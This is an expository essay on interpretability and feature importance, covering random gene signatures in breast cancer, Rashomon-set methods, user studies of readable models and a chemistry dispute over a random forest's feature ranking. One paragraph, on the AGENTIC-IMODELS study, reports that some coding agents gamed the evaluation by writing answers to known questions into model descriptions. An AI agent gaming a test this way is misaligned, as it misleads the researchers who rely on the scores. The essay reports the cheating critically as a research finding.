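They give three reasons. Many genes are correlated with the outcome (1,234 by their test), the correlations are similar in strength, and 77 patients are too few to measure them precisely. The leading genes had correlations between 0.3 and 0.5, with a typical error of about 0.1. If two genes have true correlations of 0.40 and 0.35 and their errors are independent, the weaker gene will rank higher in about 36 percent of samples.

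### Random genes that predict survival

Researchers also used signatures to argue that a mechanism found in mice or cell cultures matters in human cancer. They derived a signature of the mechanism and showed that it predicted patients' survival. Venet, Dumont and Detours (2011), in *Most Random Gene Expression Signatures Are Significantly Associated with Breast Cancer Outcome*, tested this argument on signatures unrelated to cancer. In data on 295 Dutch patients, survival was associated with signatures of laughter after a meal, social defeat in mice and the part of the body that skin cells came from.

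They then compared each of 47 published breast cancer signatures with 1,000 random gene sets of the same size. About 60 percent of the published signatures were not significantly better than the random sets, and 11 were worse than the median random set. Among random sets of more than 100 genes, over 90 percent were significantly associated with survival.

The main reason is proliferation, or how fast the tumour's cells divide, which doctors have long used to predict the course of breast cancer. Venet and colleagues built an index of proliferation from 131 genes whose activity in healthy tissue closely follows that of PCNA, a protein involved in copying DNA. In the tumours, 58 percent of all measured genes correlated with this index. When the researchers subtracted the part of each gene's activity that the index predicted, most of the association between signatures and survival disappeared.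 As a check, they shuffled the index among the patients before subtracting, and the association remained.

Averaging many genes that each correlate weakly with proliferation can produce a score that correlates strongly with it. Suppose each gene has a correlation of 0.3 with proliferation and otherwise varies independently. The average of 10 such genes correlates with proliferation at 0.71, and the average of 100 at 0.95. A large random set of genes can therefore measure proliferation well, whichever genes it contains.

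So a signature can predict survival even if its genes have no special role in the disease. Venet and colleagues stress that they haven't shown that proliferation drives breast cancer either. They also stress that a signature may be useful in the clinic without revealing a mechanism.

*A Tumor initiating cell-enriched prognostic signature for HER2+:ERα− breast cancer* defends a newer signature by objecting that Venet and colleagues tested the three unrelated signatures on only one group of patients and counted associations in either direction, though a signature with a biological basis should predict in a particular one. Both points are fair, but they don't vindicate the published signatures. In a second group of patients, only about 30 percent of those signatures beat the best 5 percent of random sets. Counting only one direction might halve the share of random sets that predict survival,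 but that share was 77 percent in the broadest test, so half of it would still be far above what chance would produce.

Later studies differ on how far the problem extends. *Significant random signatures reveals new biomarker for breast cancer* reports similar results for 48,000 random sets, though from the same Dutch patients. Random sets did much worse in pancreatic cancer. *A multi-gene signature predicts outcome in patients with pancreatic ductal adenocarcinoma* reports a test of more than 5 million random sets. Of these, 1,138 predicted outcomes in three groups of patients, and none did in a fourth.

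New breast cancer signatures still differed from earlier ones. *A robust prognostic signature for hormone-positive node-negative breast cancer* presents a 17-gene signature that performs about as well as the commercial tests OncotypeDX and Mammaprint, but shares one gene with the first and none with the second. The paper concludes that the problem probably has many equivalent solutions.

Gene signatures overlap more in groups of related genes than in individual genes. *Pathway analysis reveals functional convergence of gene expression profiles in breast cancer* compares the 70-gene signature with one based on wound healing. The signatures share only two genes, but both are rich in genes from the same 142 functional groups. *Prediction of breast cancer prognosis using gene set statistics provides signature stability* (Abraham, Kowalczyk and colleagues, 2010) therefore predicts prognosis from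 the activity of whole sets of genes.

The same thing happens with the hundred patients. If an analyst shuffles fever and pulse together, so that each patient gets both readings from someone else, each of the four rules makes 50 errors on average. The importance of each feature differs from rule to rule, but the importance of the pair is 32 for all four.

### The range of importance over all good models

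Instead of picking one of the four rules, an analyst can report how much the importance of each feature varies among them. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, developed this idea as model class reliance. They measure how much one model relies on a feature with a ratio:

model reliance = error after shuffling the feature / error before shuffling

A ratio of 1 means that the model doesn't rely on the feature. The fever rule's reliance on fever is 50/18, or 2.8, and the pulse rule's is 1.

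The analyst collects the Rashomon set, which here means all models of one type whose error is within a chosen margin of a reference model's. Model class reliance is the range from the lowest to the highest reliance on a feature among these models. For the hundred patients, it runs from 1 to 2.8 for both fever and pulse.

If the bottom of the range is well above 1, every good model of this type relies on the feature. If the top is close to 1, none of them relies on it much. A range from 1 to 2.8 means that some good rules rely heavily on fever and others do not rely on it at all.

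Fisher and colleagues prove bounds on how far the range in a sample can differ from the range in the whole population. The bounds require independent cases, and some also require a limit on how complex the models can be. To learn about the process that produced the data, an analyst must also assume that at least one good model in the set relies on the feature as much as that process does.

They applied the method to COMPAS, a secret formula that ProPublica had accused of depending on race. They looked at flexible models that predict COMPAS scores well and concluded that race, sex and unrecorded stand-ins for them are probably not the dominant factors. This conclusion again assumes that one of their good models relies on these features as much as COMPAS does.

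The range also depends on how the analyst measures error. Suppose the hospital wants probabilities instead of yes-or-no predictions. The best model gives 90 percent for patients with both signs, 50 percent for those with one and 10 percent for those with neither. Its average squared error is 0.122, while the best model that uses only one feature has an error of 0.148. If good models are those within 0.01 of the lowest error, every good model would use both features.

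### Adding resampling

Slight changes in the data can change model class reliance a great deal. Donnelly, Rudin and colleagues (2023), in *The Rashomon Importance Distribution*, drew 500 resamples from one artificial dataset of 124 cases. The number of good decision trees varied between resamples, from ten to more than ten thousand. They measured importance as a difference in error, so 0 means no reliance. For one feature, importance across the good trees ranged from −0.1 to 0.33 in one resample and from 0.33 to 0.36 in another. A researcher would conclude from the first resample that good models can do without the feature, and from the second that it is essential.

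Their method, called RID, combines the good models from many resamples. The analyst draws a resample with replacement, finds all the good models for it and calculates a feature's importance in each one. After many repetitions, the analyst averages the results:

RID at k = average over resamples of (good models with importance of at most k / all good models)

Here are three possible resamples of the hundred patients, with a margin of two errors. In the second, 8 of the 10 patients with only a fever died, instead of 5. In the third, 8 of the 10 patients with only a fast pulse died.

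| Resample | Good rules | Importance of fever | Share above 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the original | Fever, pulse, both, either | 32, 0, 16, 16 | 75% |
| Fever predicts better | Fever, either | 35, 19 | 100% |
| Pulse predicts better | Pulse, either | 0, 16 | 50% |

The average share above 0 is 75 percent. Each resample counts equally, however many good rules it has. A real analysis would use hundreds of resamples. Donnelly and colleagues prove that 738 resamples are enough to estimate such a share to within 5 percentage points with 95 percent confidence.

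That guarantee covers only the error from using a limited number of resamples. To prove that RID approaches a feature's importance in the data-generating process, they assume that models with nearly the same errors as the true process also give the features nearly the same importance. They argue this is realistic for linear models and GAMs. But the assumption fails for two identical thermometers, because a model that uses the wrong one has exactly the same errors as the true process.

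In tests on four kinds of artificial data, the method separated the relevant features from the irrelevant ones, as did four other methods. Its intervals contained the true importance about 95 percent of the time, while every other method tested almost always missed it for at least one feature. However, the features in these datasets seem to have been independent, so the tests left out nearly duplicate features, which cause the most trouble.

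Donnelly and colleagues also looked for genes that help predict how active HIV is in infected cells, using 14,614 cells from two donors. A little-studied gene, LINC00486, ranked first, with an importance above 0 in 78.4 percent of cases on average. But the range of importance included 0 in 96.2 percent of resamples, so the result is not strong evidence that good models need the gene, although they describe it that way. It is a reason to test LINC00486 in the laboratory. Resampling the cells also can't show whether the finding would hold in other people.

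### When nobody measured an important variable

Even a complete set of good models can mislead people if the table lacks a variable that matters. *Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness* (Donnelly, Katta and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that works like the earlier hallway light with a third switch. A hidden selector pairs switch A with B half the time and with C the other half. As before, the light is on when exactly one switch of the active pair is up.

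Someone who records the switches but not the selector can predict the light from A and B. This rule is always right when the selector is set to B and right half the time when it is set to C, so its accuracy is 75 percent. A rule based on A and C is equally accurate, and no rule without the selector does better. Leaving out B or C alone therefore does not lower the accuracy. If the selector were also recorded, leaving out either switch would lower the accuracy from 100 to 75 percent.

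Their method, UNIVERSE, uses the fact that each setting of the hidden variable has its own rule, here A with B or A with C. The analyst assumes a limit, 25 percent in this example, on how often any of these hidden rules would be wrong if applied to all the cases. The analyst then collects every model with an error below that limit, which should include the hidden rules, and finds the range of a feature's importance across those models. For switch B, the range is 0 to 25 percentage points.

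The analyst must widen this range to allow for sampling error and for "drift", meaning that a hidden rule may rely on a feature more in some hidden groups than in others. With a probability the analyst chooses, the widened range contains the feature's importance to the best predictor that uses both measured and unmeasured variables. This guarantee assumes that the hidden rules belong to the type of model the analyst searches.

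The allowance for drift can make the range too wide to be useful. Shuffling B lowers the A-and-B rule's accuracy by 50 percentage points when the selector is set to B and has no effect when the selector is set to C, so the drift is 50. Even with unlimited data, the guaranteed range for B runs from −50 to 75, while its true importance is 25.

Donnelly and colleagues tested the method on four real datasets, on criminal records, student dropout, credit and wine. They divided each dataset into two parts, generated the outcomes in each part from a different decision tree and hid which part each case came from. The ranges contained the true importance in more than 80 percent of trials, which was the target. But they used the correct values for the error limit and the drift, which nobody would know in practice. The test therefore supports the mathematics but doesn't show that analysts can choose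 these values well.

Donnelly and colleagues also studied a credit dataset in which every good model relies on a risk score that banks often buy from outside agencies. The best decision tree is wrong about 29 percent of applicants. If an analyst allows the hidden rules an error of 32 percent, the range for the risk score includes 0, even with no drift. They conclude that other features, such as income, could easily replace the score. Nobody has tested such a feature, so their result shows only that the data don't rule this out.

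### Breiman's lesson and Rudin's

Breiman imagined two statisticians who fit different models to the same data. Both models pass the usual checks, yet they "give different pictures of nature's mechanism". He concluded that a good fit doesn't show that a model has captured the mechanism. This applies to his own random forests too, since each forest is only one model.

Rudin concludes that researchers should estimate a feature's importance without relying on any single model. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) recommends RID for this. The advice also applies to the simple models she favours. Even if having many good models makes it likely that one of them is simple, that model's ranking of the features may not be the only reasonable one.

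Using many models shows more accurately what can be concluded from the data. But an analyst usually searches only one type of model on one version of the data, which, as Ganesh and colleagues point out, leaves out choices made while collecting and preparing the data. And if every good model uses a symptom, its importance will be high and stable.

To estimate effects, Rudin prefers matching, which compares cases that are almost identical except for one feature. Among the hundred patients, 90 percent of those with a fever and a fast pulse died, compared with 50 percent of those with only a fast pulse. Among patients without a fast pulse, 50 percent of those with a fever died, compared with 10 percent of those without. The death rate was 40 percentage points higher with a fever in both comparisons, and matching on fever gives the same difference for a fast pulse. Matching therefore treats the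 two features equally, unlike the single-feature rules. But if a severe infection causes the fever, the fast pulse and the deaths, a drug that only lowers the fever might not prevent any deaths.

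## Whether people understand the models they read

A scientist can choose a suitable importance score, check it against other good models and still misread the result. Rudin's case for simple models assumes that people read them well. Researchers have tested this assumption on members of the public, data scientists and doctors, but their studies didn't all measure the same thing.

### Four things a study can measure

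A researcher could test whether people understand the New York ozone regression in several ways. One is to ask them to predict the formula's output for a given day, which tests whether they can follow its arithmetic. Another is to see whether they notice when the formula is wrong, such as when it predicts an impossible −24 parts per billion of ozone for a day with a temperature of 57, a sun reading of 100 and wind of 18. The researcher could also test whether officials who have the formula issue better smog warnings than officials who don't, or whether people have learned something true about ozone, such as how it would change if the weather were warmer.

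People can pass one of these tests and fail another. Anyone who can multiply can predict the formula's output without learning anything about ozone.

Scientists who ask what drives a prediction usually want to learn something true about the subject, but researchers rarely test whether they succeed. This is hard to test partly because the experimenter has to know the right answer. Many studies instead ask whether people like or trust an explanation. *Position* examined 617 papers on explaining models from leading machine-learning conferences, and only about 11 percent reported a study with users.

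### Pricing flats with a formula

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues describe four experiments with 3,800 people, whom they recruited online. The participants were laypeople, not estate agents or data scientists. They estimated the selling prices of flats in New York with help from a linear regression. The short version was:

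price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

A longer version used eight features, including the number of bedrooms, the maintenance fee and the distance to the subway. Some people saw the weights, and others saw only the prediction. Everyone saw the same facts about each flat, and with one exception both versions gave the same rounded prediction. Any difference in behaviour therefore came from how the researchers presented the model.

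In the first experiment, people practised on ten flats. For each of twelve new ones, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and then estimated the price themselves. The last two flats were designed to make the model predict badly. The model's formula adds $350,000 for every bathroom, however few bedrooms there are, so it values an invented flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms at $1.5 million.

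The second experiment repeated the first with prices divided by ten, in case New York's prices had confused people. In the third, people priced every flat before they saw the model. The fourth added a warning about unusual flats.

The table gives effect sizes calculated from the paper's test statistics. Each is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation among individuals. Effect sizes of 0.09 or less here are indistinguishable from zero.

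| Comparison | First (1,250 people) | Second (750) | Third (1,000) | Fourth (800) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting the model's output: short visible formula against the other versions | 0.88 better | 0.98 better | not tested | not tested |
| Following the model: short visible formula against long hidden one | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.09 | not tested |
| Correcting the price of the three-bathroom flat: visible formula against hidden one | 0.19 worse | 0.34 worse | 0.01 | 0.37 worse; 0.00 with a warning |

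The short visible formula made the model much easier to predict. The effect size was 0.9, which means that a random person who saw the formula would predict the model better than a random person from the other groups about 74 percent of the time. But people who saw all eight weights predicted the model worse than every other group, including people who saw no weights. One of the eight weights, on the total number of rooms, was negative because that number overlaps with the numbers of bedrooms and bathrooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that this weight may have looked like a mistake, as weights distorted by multicollinearity often do.

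Seeing the weights in the model's short formula didn't measurably improve people's estimates, although having any model improved them a great deal, with an effect size of about 1.1 in the first experiment. On ordinary flats, people would have done better by copying the model's predictions, but those who saw the short formula stayed no closer to the predictions than those whose model had a long, hidden formula.

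People who saw the weights were also worse at correcting the model's mistakes. In the first experiment, their estimates for the three-bathroom flat were about $37,000 closer to the model's mistaken $1.5 million, a small difference. The other test case was a real flat with one bedroom and two bathrooms that had sold for $649,000, but the short formula priced it at $1.19 million. People who could see the weights made larger errors on this flat than people who couldn't, and people with no model did best.

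This harm disappeared in the third experiment, perhaps because people had already studied each flat before the weights could distract them. Or people in the earlier experiments may have stuck too closely to their own guesses about what the model would predict, so the fourth experiment left out that guess. The harm returned, except among people who saw a message saying that the flat had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms.

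For an even stranger flat, with three bathrooms in 350 square feet, the warning reduced the effect from 0.35 to 0.16, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The results suggest that the weights had distracted people, but they don't prove it, because the warning also told people to take the oddity into account.

None of the four experiments tested what people had learned about flats, but a pilot for the third gives a hint. People who had seen the short formula began to make estimates close to the model's before they saw its prediction for a new flat. They had probably learned the model's price per bathroom and per square foot. If so, they had also learned the part of its rule that fails for a small flat with three bathrooms.

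### Data scientists who trusted the plots

Training should help people read models, but it doesn't always help enough. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) planted faults in a table of American incomes from 1994 and gave it to data scientists. For example, they took a tenth of the people who earned more than $50,000 and changed their ages to 38, the average in the table. Analysts sometimes fill in missing values with the average. The model then predicted unusually high incomes at 38, and its graph for age had a spike there.

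Eleven data scientists at a large technology company explored the table, six using a GAM and five using boosted trees explained with SHAP. The two models were almost equally accurate. Only four people questioned the spike at 38, three noticed that the table recorded education twice, and one noticed that three job labels meant the same thing. Yet on average they rated their confidence that they understood the plots at 5.6 out of 7. One GAM user remarked on the high incomes at 38 and added, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

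Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists, each of whom saw plots from one of the two tools. The GAM group answered questions about the plots more accurately and found the work less demanding. This supports Rudin's preference for readable models, but the two tools draw their plots differently, which could explain some of the gap. Three of the researchers had helped create the GAM software.

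Few people in either group understood the plots well. When asked what the score on the axis meant, 5.6 percent described it accurately for plots of a single prediction, and 1.9 percent for plots that ranked the features. About half didn't understand the scores at all.

The researchers rearranged the feature names for about half of the participants, so that the least important features appeared the most important. These participants had less confidence in the model, but they were no more likely than the others to voice suspicions or oppose using it. GAM users were more sceptical than SHAP users. One person who saw a SHAP plot with rearranged names went through the features and concluded that the prediction "makes actual sense". Across all groups, about two thirds of participants thought the model was ready for use.

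Participants with more experience of machine learning read the plots more accurately and were less willing to deploy the model. Experience probably helps, though even experienced participants sometimes accepted scrambled plots.

### Models for AI agents to read

Data scientists now leave some of this reading to AI agents. *AGENTIC-IMODELS* (Singh, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes models designed for such readers. The researchers printed each fitted model as text, gave the text to a language model and asked it questions, such as what the fitted model would predict for a new case, which feature mattered most, or what input would produce a given output. They wrote 200 questions and kept 157 of them hidden from the agents that designed the models.

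The language model answered 69 percent of the hidden questions correctly when it read a linear regression, 66 percent when it read a small tree, 49 percent for an explainable boosting machine, and 17 percent for TabPFN, a tabular foundation model. Rudin would expect this order, but no people took the test, and most of the questions concern the behaviour of the model being read rather than the world.

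Coding agents then designed new models to predict well and score well on the questions. One of these models, HingeEBM, ranked almost as high as TabPFN for accuracy and scored 71 percent on the questions. Some agents cheated by printing the answers to known questions in the model's description, which the hidden questions exposed. A less obvious problem is that HingeEBM prints a simplified linear equation but makes its predictions with a more complicated formula, so readers see a summary that differs from the model. Rudin makes the same complaint about explanations of black boxes.

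Singh and colleagues also had four AI agents use the new models to answer research questions about 13 datasets, and a language model graded their work against analyses by experts. The agents' average scores were 8 to 73 percent higher with the new models than with standard tools. This test comes closer than most human studies to measuring what a reader learns about the subject, though the experts' analyses can be wrong.

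### Studies with clinicians

People paid a small amount to price flats may tell us little about a scientist who has studied a subject for years. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues say that experts, or people working in medicine, might behave differently. Few studies compare experts' use of interpretable models with their use of black boxes that come with explanations, and most of the evidence comes from clinicians.

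Gambetti, Han and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, reviewed 31 studies in which clinicians or other medical staff evaluated explainable AI systems. More than 80 percent of the studies used post-hoc explanations, and the typical sample had fewer than 25 clinicians. They classified only two of the studies under interpretable models.

One of the two studies, by Brennan and colleagues in 2019, tested a tool that estimates the risk of complications after surgery. Doctors classified patients' risk better with the tool, by a net 12 percent for kidney injury and 16 percent for admission to intensive care. But the tool combined GAMs with random forests and showed only the top three features for each patient. The doctors never read a whole formula, so the study can't show whether a simple model helped them.

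The other study comes closer to a direct comparison. In 2024, Gombolay and colleagues gave clinicians advice about neurological patients, either with no explanation or with one of several kinds, including decision trees and feature importance. The clinicians found the trees easiest to understand. But clinicians who found the explanations clearer tended to perform worse, as did those with more experience in neurology. These are only correlations, but they are a good reason not to judge a model by whether experts say they understand it.

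Recent studies still mostly ask for opinions:

- In a 2025 study by Hur and colleagues, which Gambetti and colleagues describe, 63 clinicians used a model that predicts how much blood a patient will need during surgery. They trusted it more when a written clinical explanation accompanied the SHAP plot.
- *Explainable AI for Clinical Outcome Prediction* (2025) reports that 32 clinicians, mostly nurses, compared four kinds of explanation for predictions of death in intensive care. They strongly preferred paragraphs written by a language model.
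- In *Ethical and Explainable AI in Reusable MLOps Pipelines* (2026), ten clinicians looked at three patients each and rated the usefulness of SHAP, LIME and counterfactual explanations from 1 to 5.

These results help designers, but a clear paragraph can be popular even if it misdescribes the model.

*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) argues that explanations of black-box models can be useful even if they don't reproduce the models' reasoning. It cites a study by Senoner and colleagues in which explanations improved the joint performance of clinicians and AI, and a 2021 study by Wang and Yin in which explanations helped people predict how a model's output would respond to changes in its inputs. This evidence supports the paper's claim, but it doesn't show that a readable model would have helped less.

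One study in the review did measure learning. Ellenrieder and colleagues tested radiologists in 2023 with systems that analyse scans for cancer. The radiologists learned more from an accurate system when it highlighted the image regions behind its predictions. They learned false lessons from an inaccurate system, though highlighting reduced this effect. The study used pixels as inputs and had no interpretable model for comparison, but a similar experiment could use named features. Researchers could generate data from a process they know, give some experts a GAM and others a black box with SHAP, and ask both groups which features affect the outcome.

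### When readers already have an answer

Expert knowledge can help. The engineers who inspected the manhole data and the doctors who questioned the asthma rule found problems that the data analysts could have missed. Similarly, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues designed the three-bathroom trap by looking at the $350,000 weight and working out where it would fail, which they say would have been harder with a black box. The same weights seem to have distracted their participants, but the researchers had time to study the formula and were looking for a weakness.

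Experts may also accept an explanation because it matches what they already believe. In interviews for *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, a senior doctor preferred one method because "it fits with my ground truth". Seven clinicians wanted explanations that fitted their own way of thinking, while four wanted plausible ones that could support or challenge their views. *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* warns of a "white box paradox", in which a persuasive explanation makes people trust wrong advice.

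Some researchers define interpretability as agreement with experts. *A Comparative Framework for Evaluating Foundation Models on Tabular Data* (2026) gives a model a better score if its most important features are the ones clinicians expect, such as haemoglobin and ferritin for iron deficiency. This is a sensible way to catch a broken model, but a model that repeats a common medical mistake would also score well, and one that found something new would score badly.

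Agreement with experts is also the most common check in practice. For *Position*, published in July 2026, researchers surveyed 43 people who work with explanations, about two thirds of them academics. Eighteen had used interpretable models in a recent project, and nine of those had used nothing else. The survey asked how they had checked that their explanations were correct, and they could give more than one answer:

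| Check | Respondents (of 43) |
|---|---|
| Compared the explanation with expert knowledge | 20 |
| Ran sanity checks suited to the subject | 17 |
| Used a quantitative measure | 12 |
| Ran a user study | 7 |
| Didn't check, but the explanation matched their expectations | 5 |
| Didn't check, and weren't sure it was correct | 3 |

None of the nine who used only interpretable models had used a quantitative measure. They didn't need one to confirm that the explanation matched the model, but eight of them wanted to understand patterns in their data, which requires a separate check.

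Suppose that scientists read 100 weights as claims about the world, and 80 of the claims are true. Experts already believed 70 of the true claims and 10 of the 20 false ones. If the experts check the claims against their expectations and accept only what they already believed, they accept 80 claims, 10 of them false. The check lowers the share of false claims from 20 to 12.5 percent, so it is useful to a hospital that wants to avoid strange mistakes.

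But the experts have also rejected all 10 of the true claims that were new to them, and they are now more confident in 10 false beliefs. To tell the new discoveries from the errors, they need evidence that doesn't depend on their existing beliefs, such as an experiment.

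## A test in chemistry, from feature ranking to experiment

Chemists at Princeton University and the drug company Merck used a random forest's feature ranking to choose a laboratory experiment. Their paper, *Predicting reaction performance in C–N cross-coupling using machine learning* (Ahneman, Estrada and colleagues, 2018), reported that the model predicted accurately, that the ranking suggested a chemical mechanism, and that experiments supported this mechanism. Two other researchers then got almost the same accuracy using random numbers as the features. The dispute led the Princeton group to test its model more strictly, and eventually to interpret one of the model's top features differently.

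### Drug fragments that spoil a reaction

The Buchwald–Hartwig reaction joins an amine, a nitrogen compound, to a ring of carbon atoms. Chemists start with an aryl halide, a ring molecule that carries a halogen such as bromine. In a step called oxidative addition, a palladium atom inserts between the ring and the halogen. The amine then takes the halogen's place. The reaction is useful for making drugs, but it tends to work poorly on molecules that contain an isoxazole, a five-sided ring with an oxygen atom next to a nitrogen atom.

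Ahneman and colleagues wanted to predict a reaction's yield (the product as a percentage of the theoretical maximum) when an isoxazole is present. Building each isoxazole into a larger molecule would have taken too long, so they added it as a separate ingredient. Using a robot, they ran every combination of 15 aryl halides, 4 ligands (molecules that bind to the palladium and adjust its behaviour), 3 bases and 23 additives, one of them a control. Further controls brought the total to 4,608 tiny reactions, of which about 30 percent gave no product.

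Software calculated 120 descriptors for each reaction, such as the electric charges on particular atoms and the frequencies at which the molecules vibrate. To a chemist, these are named features. The team trained models on 70 percent of the reactions and tested them on the rest. Linear regression predicted badly, even with ridge or lasso penalties or after the team removed correlated descriptors. A neural network did much better, and a random forest did best, with an R² of 0.92 and a typical error of 7.8 percentage points. Even a forest trained on 5 percent of the reactions beat a linear regression trained on 70 percent.

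The result seems to support Breiman, because the readable model missed much of the pattern. But the published comparison doesn't include a GAM, so it doesn't show how well the models Rudin prefers would have done.

### From the ranking to the laboratory

To rank the descriptors, the team shuffled each one, retrained the forest and recorded how much the error rose. Four of the top five belonged to the additive:

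- the NMR shift of carbon 3, the carbon next to the nitrogen (an NMR shift is a magnetic signal that depends on the electrons around an atom);
- the energy of the lowest empty orbital, where the molecule would accept extra electrons;
- the electric charge on the ring's oxygen atom;
- the electric charge on carbon 5, on the other side of the oxygen.

The chemists thought these descriptors all reflected how readily the additive accepts electrons. Palladium gives up electrons during oxidative addition, so they suspected it was inserting itself between the oxygen and nitrogen of electron-poor isoxazoles. Palladium tied up in this side reaction would not be available for the intended one. Other metals were known to react with isoxazoles this way, but palladium was not.

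The chemists supplied the mechanism from their knowledge of palladium, since the ranking alone doesn't imply it. Importance scores have no sign, so they couldn't show whether electron-poor additives raised or lowered the yield, and a linear model using the same descriptors predicted poorly.

To test it, the chemists took the two isoxazoles with the smallest and largest calculated shifts at carbon 3 among the test additives, labeled 1a and 1b, and mixed each with a palladium compound in benzene at room temperature. 1a did not react, but within an hour 1b had formed a new substance. Measurements of its mass and NMR signals gave strong evidence that palladium had inserted between the oxygen and the nitrogen. The chemists then made each isoxazole compete with an aryl bromide. With 1a present, the palladium reacted only with the bromide, but with 1b it reacted with both in roughly equal amounts.

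This is much better evidence than the ranking, because the chemists chose which isoxazole to combine with the palladium. They had found a side reaction that nobody had reported, but they hadn't shown that it caused the low yields in the dataset. The palladium in this experiment carried a different ligand from the four in the dataset, and 1a and 1b differ in more than their NMR shifts. Ahneman and colleagues wrote that "one should be hesitant to perform direct causal inference" from such models, and acknowledged that chemists could have reached the same hypothesis by other means.

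### Random numbers in place of chemistry

Kangway Chuang and Michael Keiser, of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), read an early online version of the study. According to UCSF's *Training computers to think more like scientists*, Chuang found flaws in key graphs and tables within days, and the two helped the Princeton group fix minor bugs in its code. They then ran their own control and published it as *Comment on “Predicting reaction performance in C–N cross-coupling using machine learning”* (2018).

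They replaced each ingredient's descriptors with random numbers, which identified the ingredient but carried no chemical information, and trained the same kind of forest. The review *When Yield Prediction Does Not Yield Prediction* reports an R² of 0.91 and a typical error of 7.9 percentage points on the random split, compared with 0.92 and 7.8 for the real descriptors. Plain labels, which record only whether each ingredient is present, did almost as well.

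A model can predict yields from random numbers because the same ingredients recur across reactions. Each additive appears in 180 reactions, one for every combination of halide, ligand and base, so a random 70 percent of the data includes about 126 of them. If a harmful additive is assigned the random number 0.8 and the others are all below 0.7, a tree can split at 0.7 and predict low yields above the split. The tree can do this because the number identifies the additive, even though it contains no information about the additive's chemistry.

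The test with very little training data has the same problem, because five percent of the dataset is about 230 reactions, or about ten for each additive.

So the R² of 0.92 was no evidence that the forest had learned any chemistry from the descriptors. A forest trained on random numbers in place of the descriptors would also produce an importance ranking, and its top-ranked feature would be meaningless. This is a problem for Breiman's view that accuracy on new cases makes a model's information trustworthy. The test reactions were new combinations of ingredients that also appeared in the training data.

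Keiser told UCSF that the study had failed to prove that chemical features mattered to the reactions, but that the control didn't mean they were irrelevant.

### Additives absent from the training data

A label can't help with an ingredient that the model has never seen, so an out-of-sample test removes the shortcut. In the original study, the team ran such a test by training the forest on additives from two of the three laboratory plates and predicting the yields for eight additives on the third, with an R² of 0.83. But Chuang and Keiser found that models using labels or random numbers did about as well overall on this test too.

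Estrada, Ahneman and colleagues (2018) explained in *Response to Comment on “Predicting reaction performance in C–N cross-coupling”* that six of the eight additives on the third plate had close to average yields, so a model could do well by treating every new additive as average. The descriptors helped with the unusual additives. For one mild poison, the forest with descriptors had an R² of 0.90, compared with 0.31 for the forest with labels.

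When Chuang and Keiser held out the second plate, the R² of the forest with descriptors fell to 0.19. All four severe poisons were on that plate, so the training data contained none. Estrada and colleagues moved one of the poisons into the training data in exchange for an ordinary additive, and the R² rose to 0.64. The forest with labels had an R² of only 0.19 on the same test.

They then swapped one, two or three of the four poisons in every possible combination, which gave 4 + 6 + 4 = 14 test sets:

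| What the forest knew about the additive | Average R² | Standard deviation across test sets |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical descriptors | 0.63 | 0.12 |
| Nothing | 0.54 | 0.15 |
| Random numbers | 0.47 | 0.15 |
| A label | 0.36 | 0.19 |

The forest had chemical descriptors for the halide, ligand and base in every row. With labels for all the ingredients, the average was again 0.36, with a standard deviation of 0.20. Estrada and colleagues emphasize the statistically significant gap between 0.63 and 0.36, and conclude that their descriptors do more than identify the ingredients.

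But labels are a weak baseline in this test because they do worse than no information. Suppose that ordinary additives allow a yield of 40 percent and poisons 10 percent, and that the training data include twelve ordinary additives and three poisons. A forest without information about the additive predicts the average, 34. A forest with labels can learn to predict 10 for the three known poisons and 40 for everything else. If the new additive is also a poison, the forest with labels predicts 40, which is further than 34 from the true yield of 10.

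The fairer comparison is between 0.63 and 0.54. The model scores 0.54 without any information about the additive, because some halides, ligands and bases give better yields whatever else is in the mixture. Including the additive's descriptors reduces the unexplained variation from 46 to 37 percent, or by about a fifth. The descriptors do contribute, if this result holds up, but much less than a reader would assume from 0.63 or 0.92. Their contribution also varies with the choice of test set. The 14 sets share many of the same reactions, so they amount to far fewer than 14 independent tests, and the team designed them after learning which additives were poisons.

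An easier test in the same reply showed a similar gap. The researchers ranked the additives by average yield and held out every fourth one from the middle of the list, so that the training data always covered the full range. The average R² was 0.69 with descriptors and 0.61 with labels, though the 0.61 is reported only in a note.

The chemist Olexandr Isayev told Chemistry World that the truth was "probably somewhere in between". Based on these figures, Chuang and Keiser were right that the original tests didn't show what the descriptors added, but the Princeton group was probably right that the descriptors added something.

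### Thousands of reactions but few additives

Even if the additive's descriptors clearly improved the predictions, that wouldn't show which of them matters. Each additive has one calculated NMR shift at carbon 3, which is the same in all 180 of its reactions. The 3,955 reactions used in later analyses include only 22 additives, so the dataset has at most 22 different values of the shift.

This makes comparisons between descriptors very uncertain. If a descriptor has a true correlation of 0.5 with the average yields of additives like these, an estimate from 22 of them will typically be off by about 0.16. An analyst who wrongly treated the 3,955 reactions as independent would expect an error of about 0.01. The descriptors are also correlated with one another, since a change in a molecule's electrons can alter its NMR shifts, charges and orbital energies together. And with only four severe poisons,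 any property those four happen to share could look important.

Estrada and colleagues offered two further checks, but neither solves this problem. In one, they shuffled the yields among the reactions and retrained the forest, and its average R² fell to −0.01. This shows that the forest doesn't find patterns in noise. They also took it to show that the model "encodes meaningful information". But a forest trained on random barcodes would also fail on shuffled yields, because shuffling breaks the link between each ingredient and its results. The check therefore can't show whether the forest learned chemistry or only used the features as labels for the ingredients.

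They also repeated the ranking with the less biased forest that Strobl and colleagues recommend. The NMR shifts at carbon 3 of the additive and of the aryl halide were again in the top five, and a single decision tree used the same two features for its first splits. This makes it less likely that the ranking came from a quirk of one algorithm. But all three models were trained on the same few additives, so they could share the same mistake.

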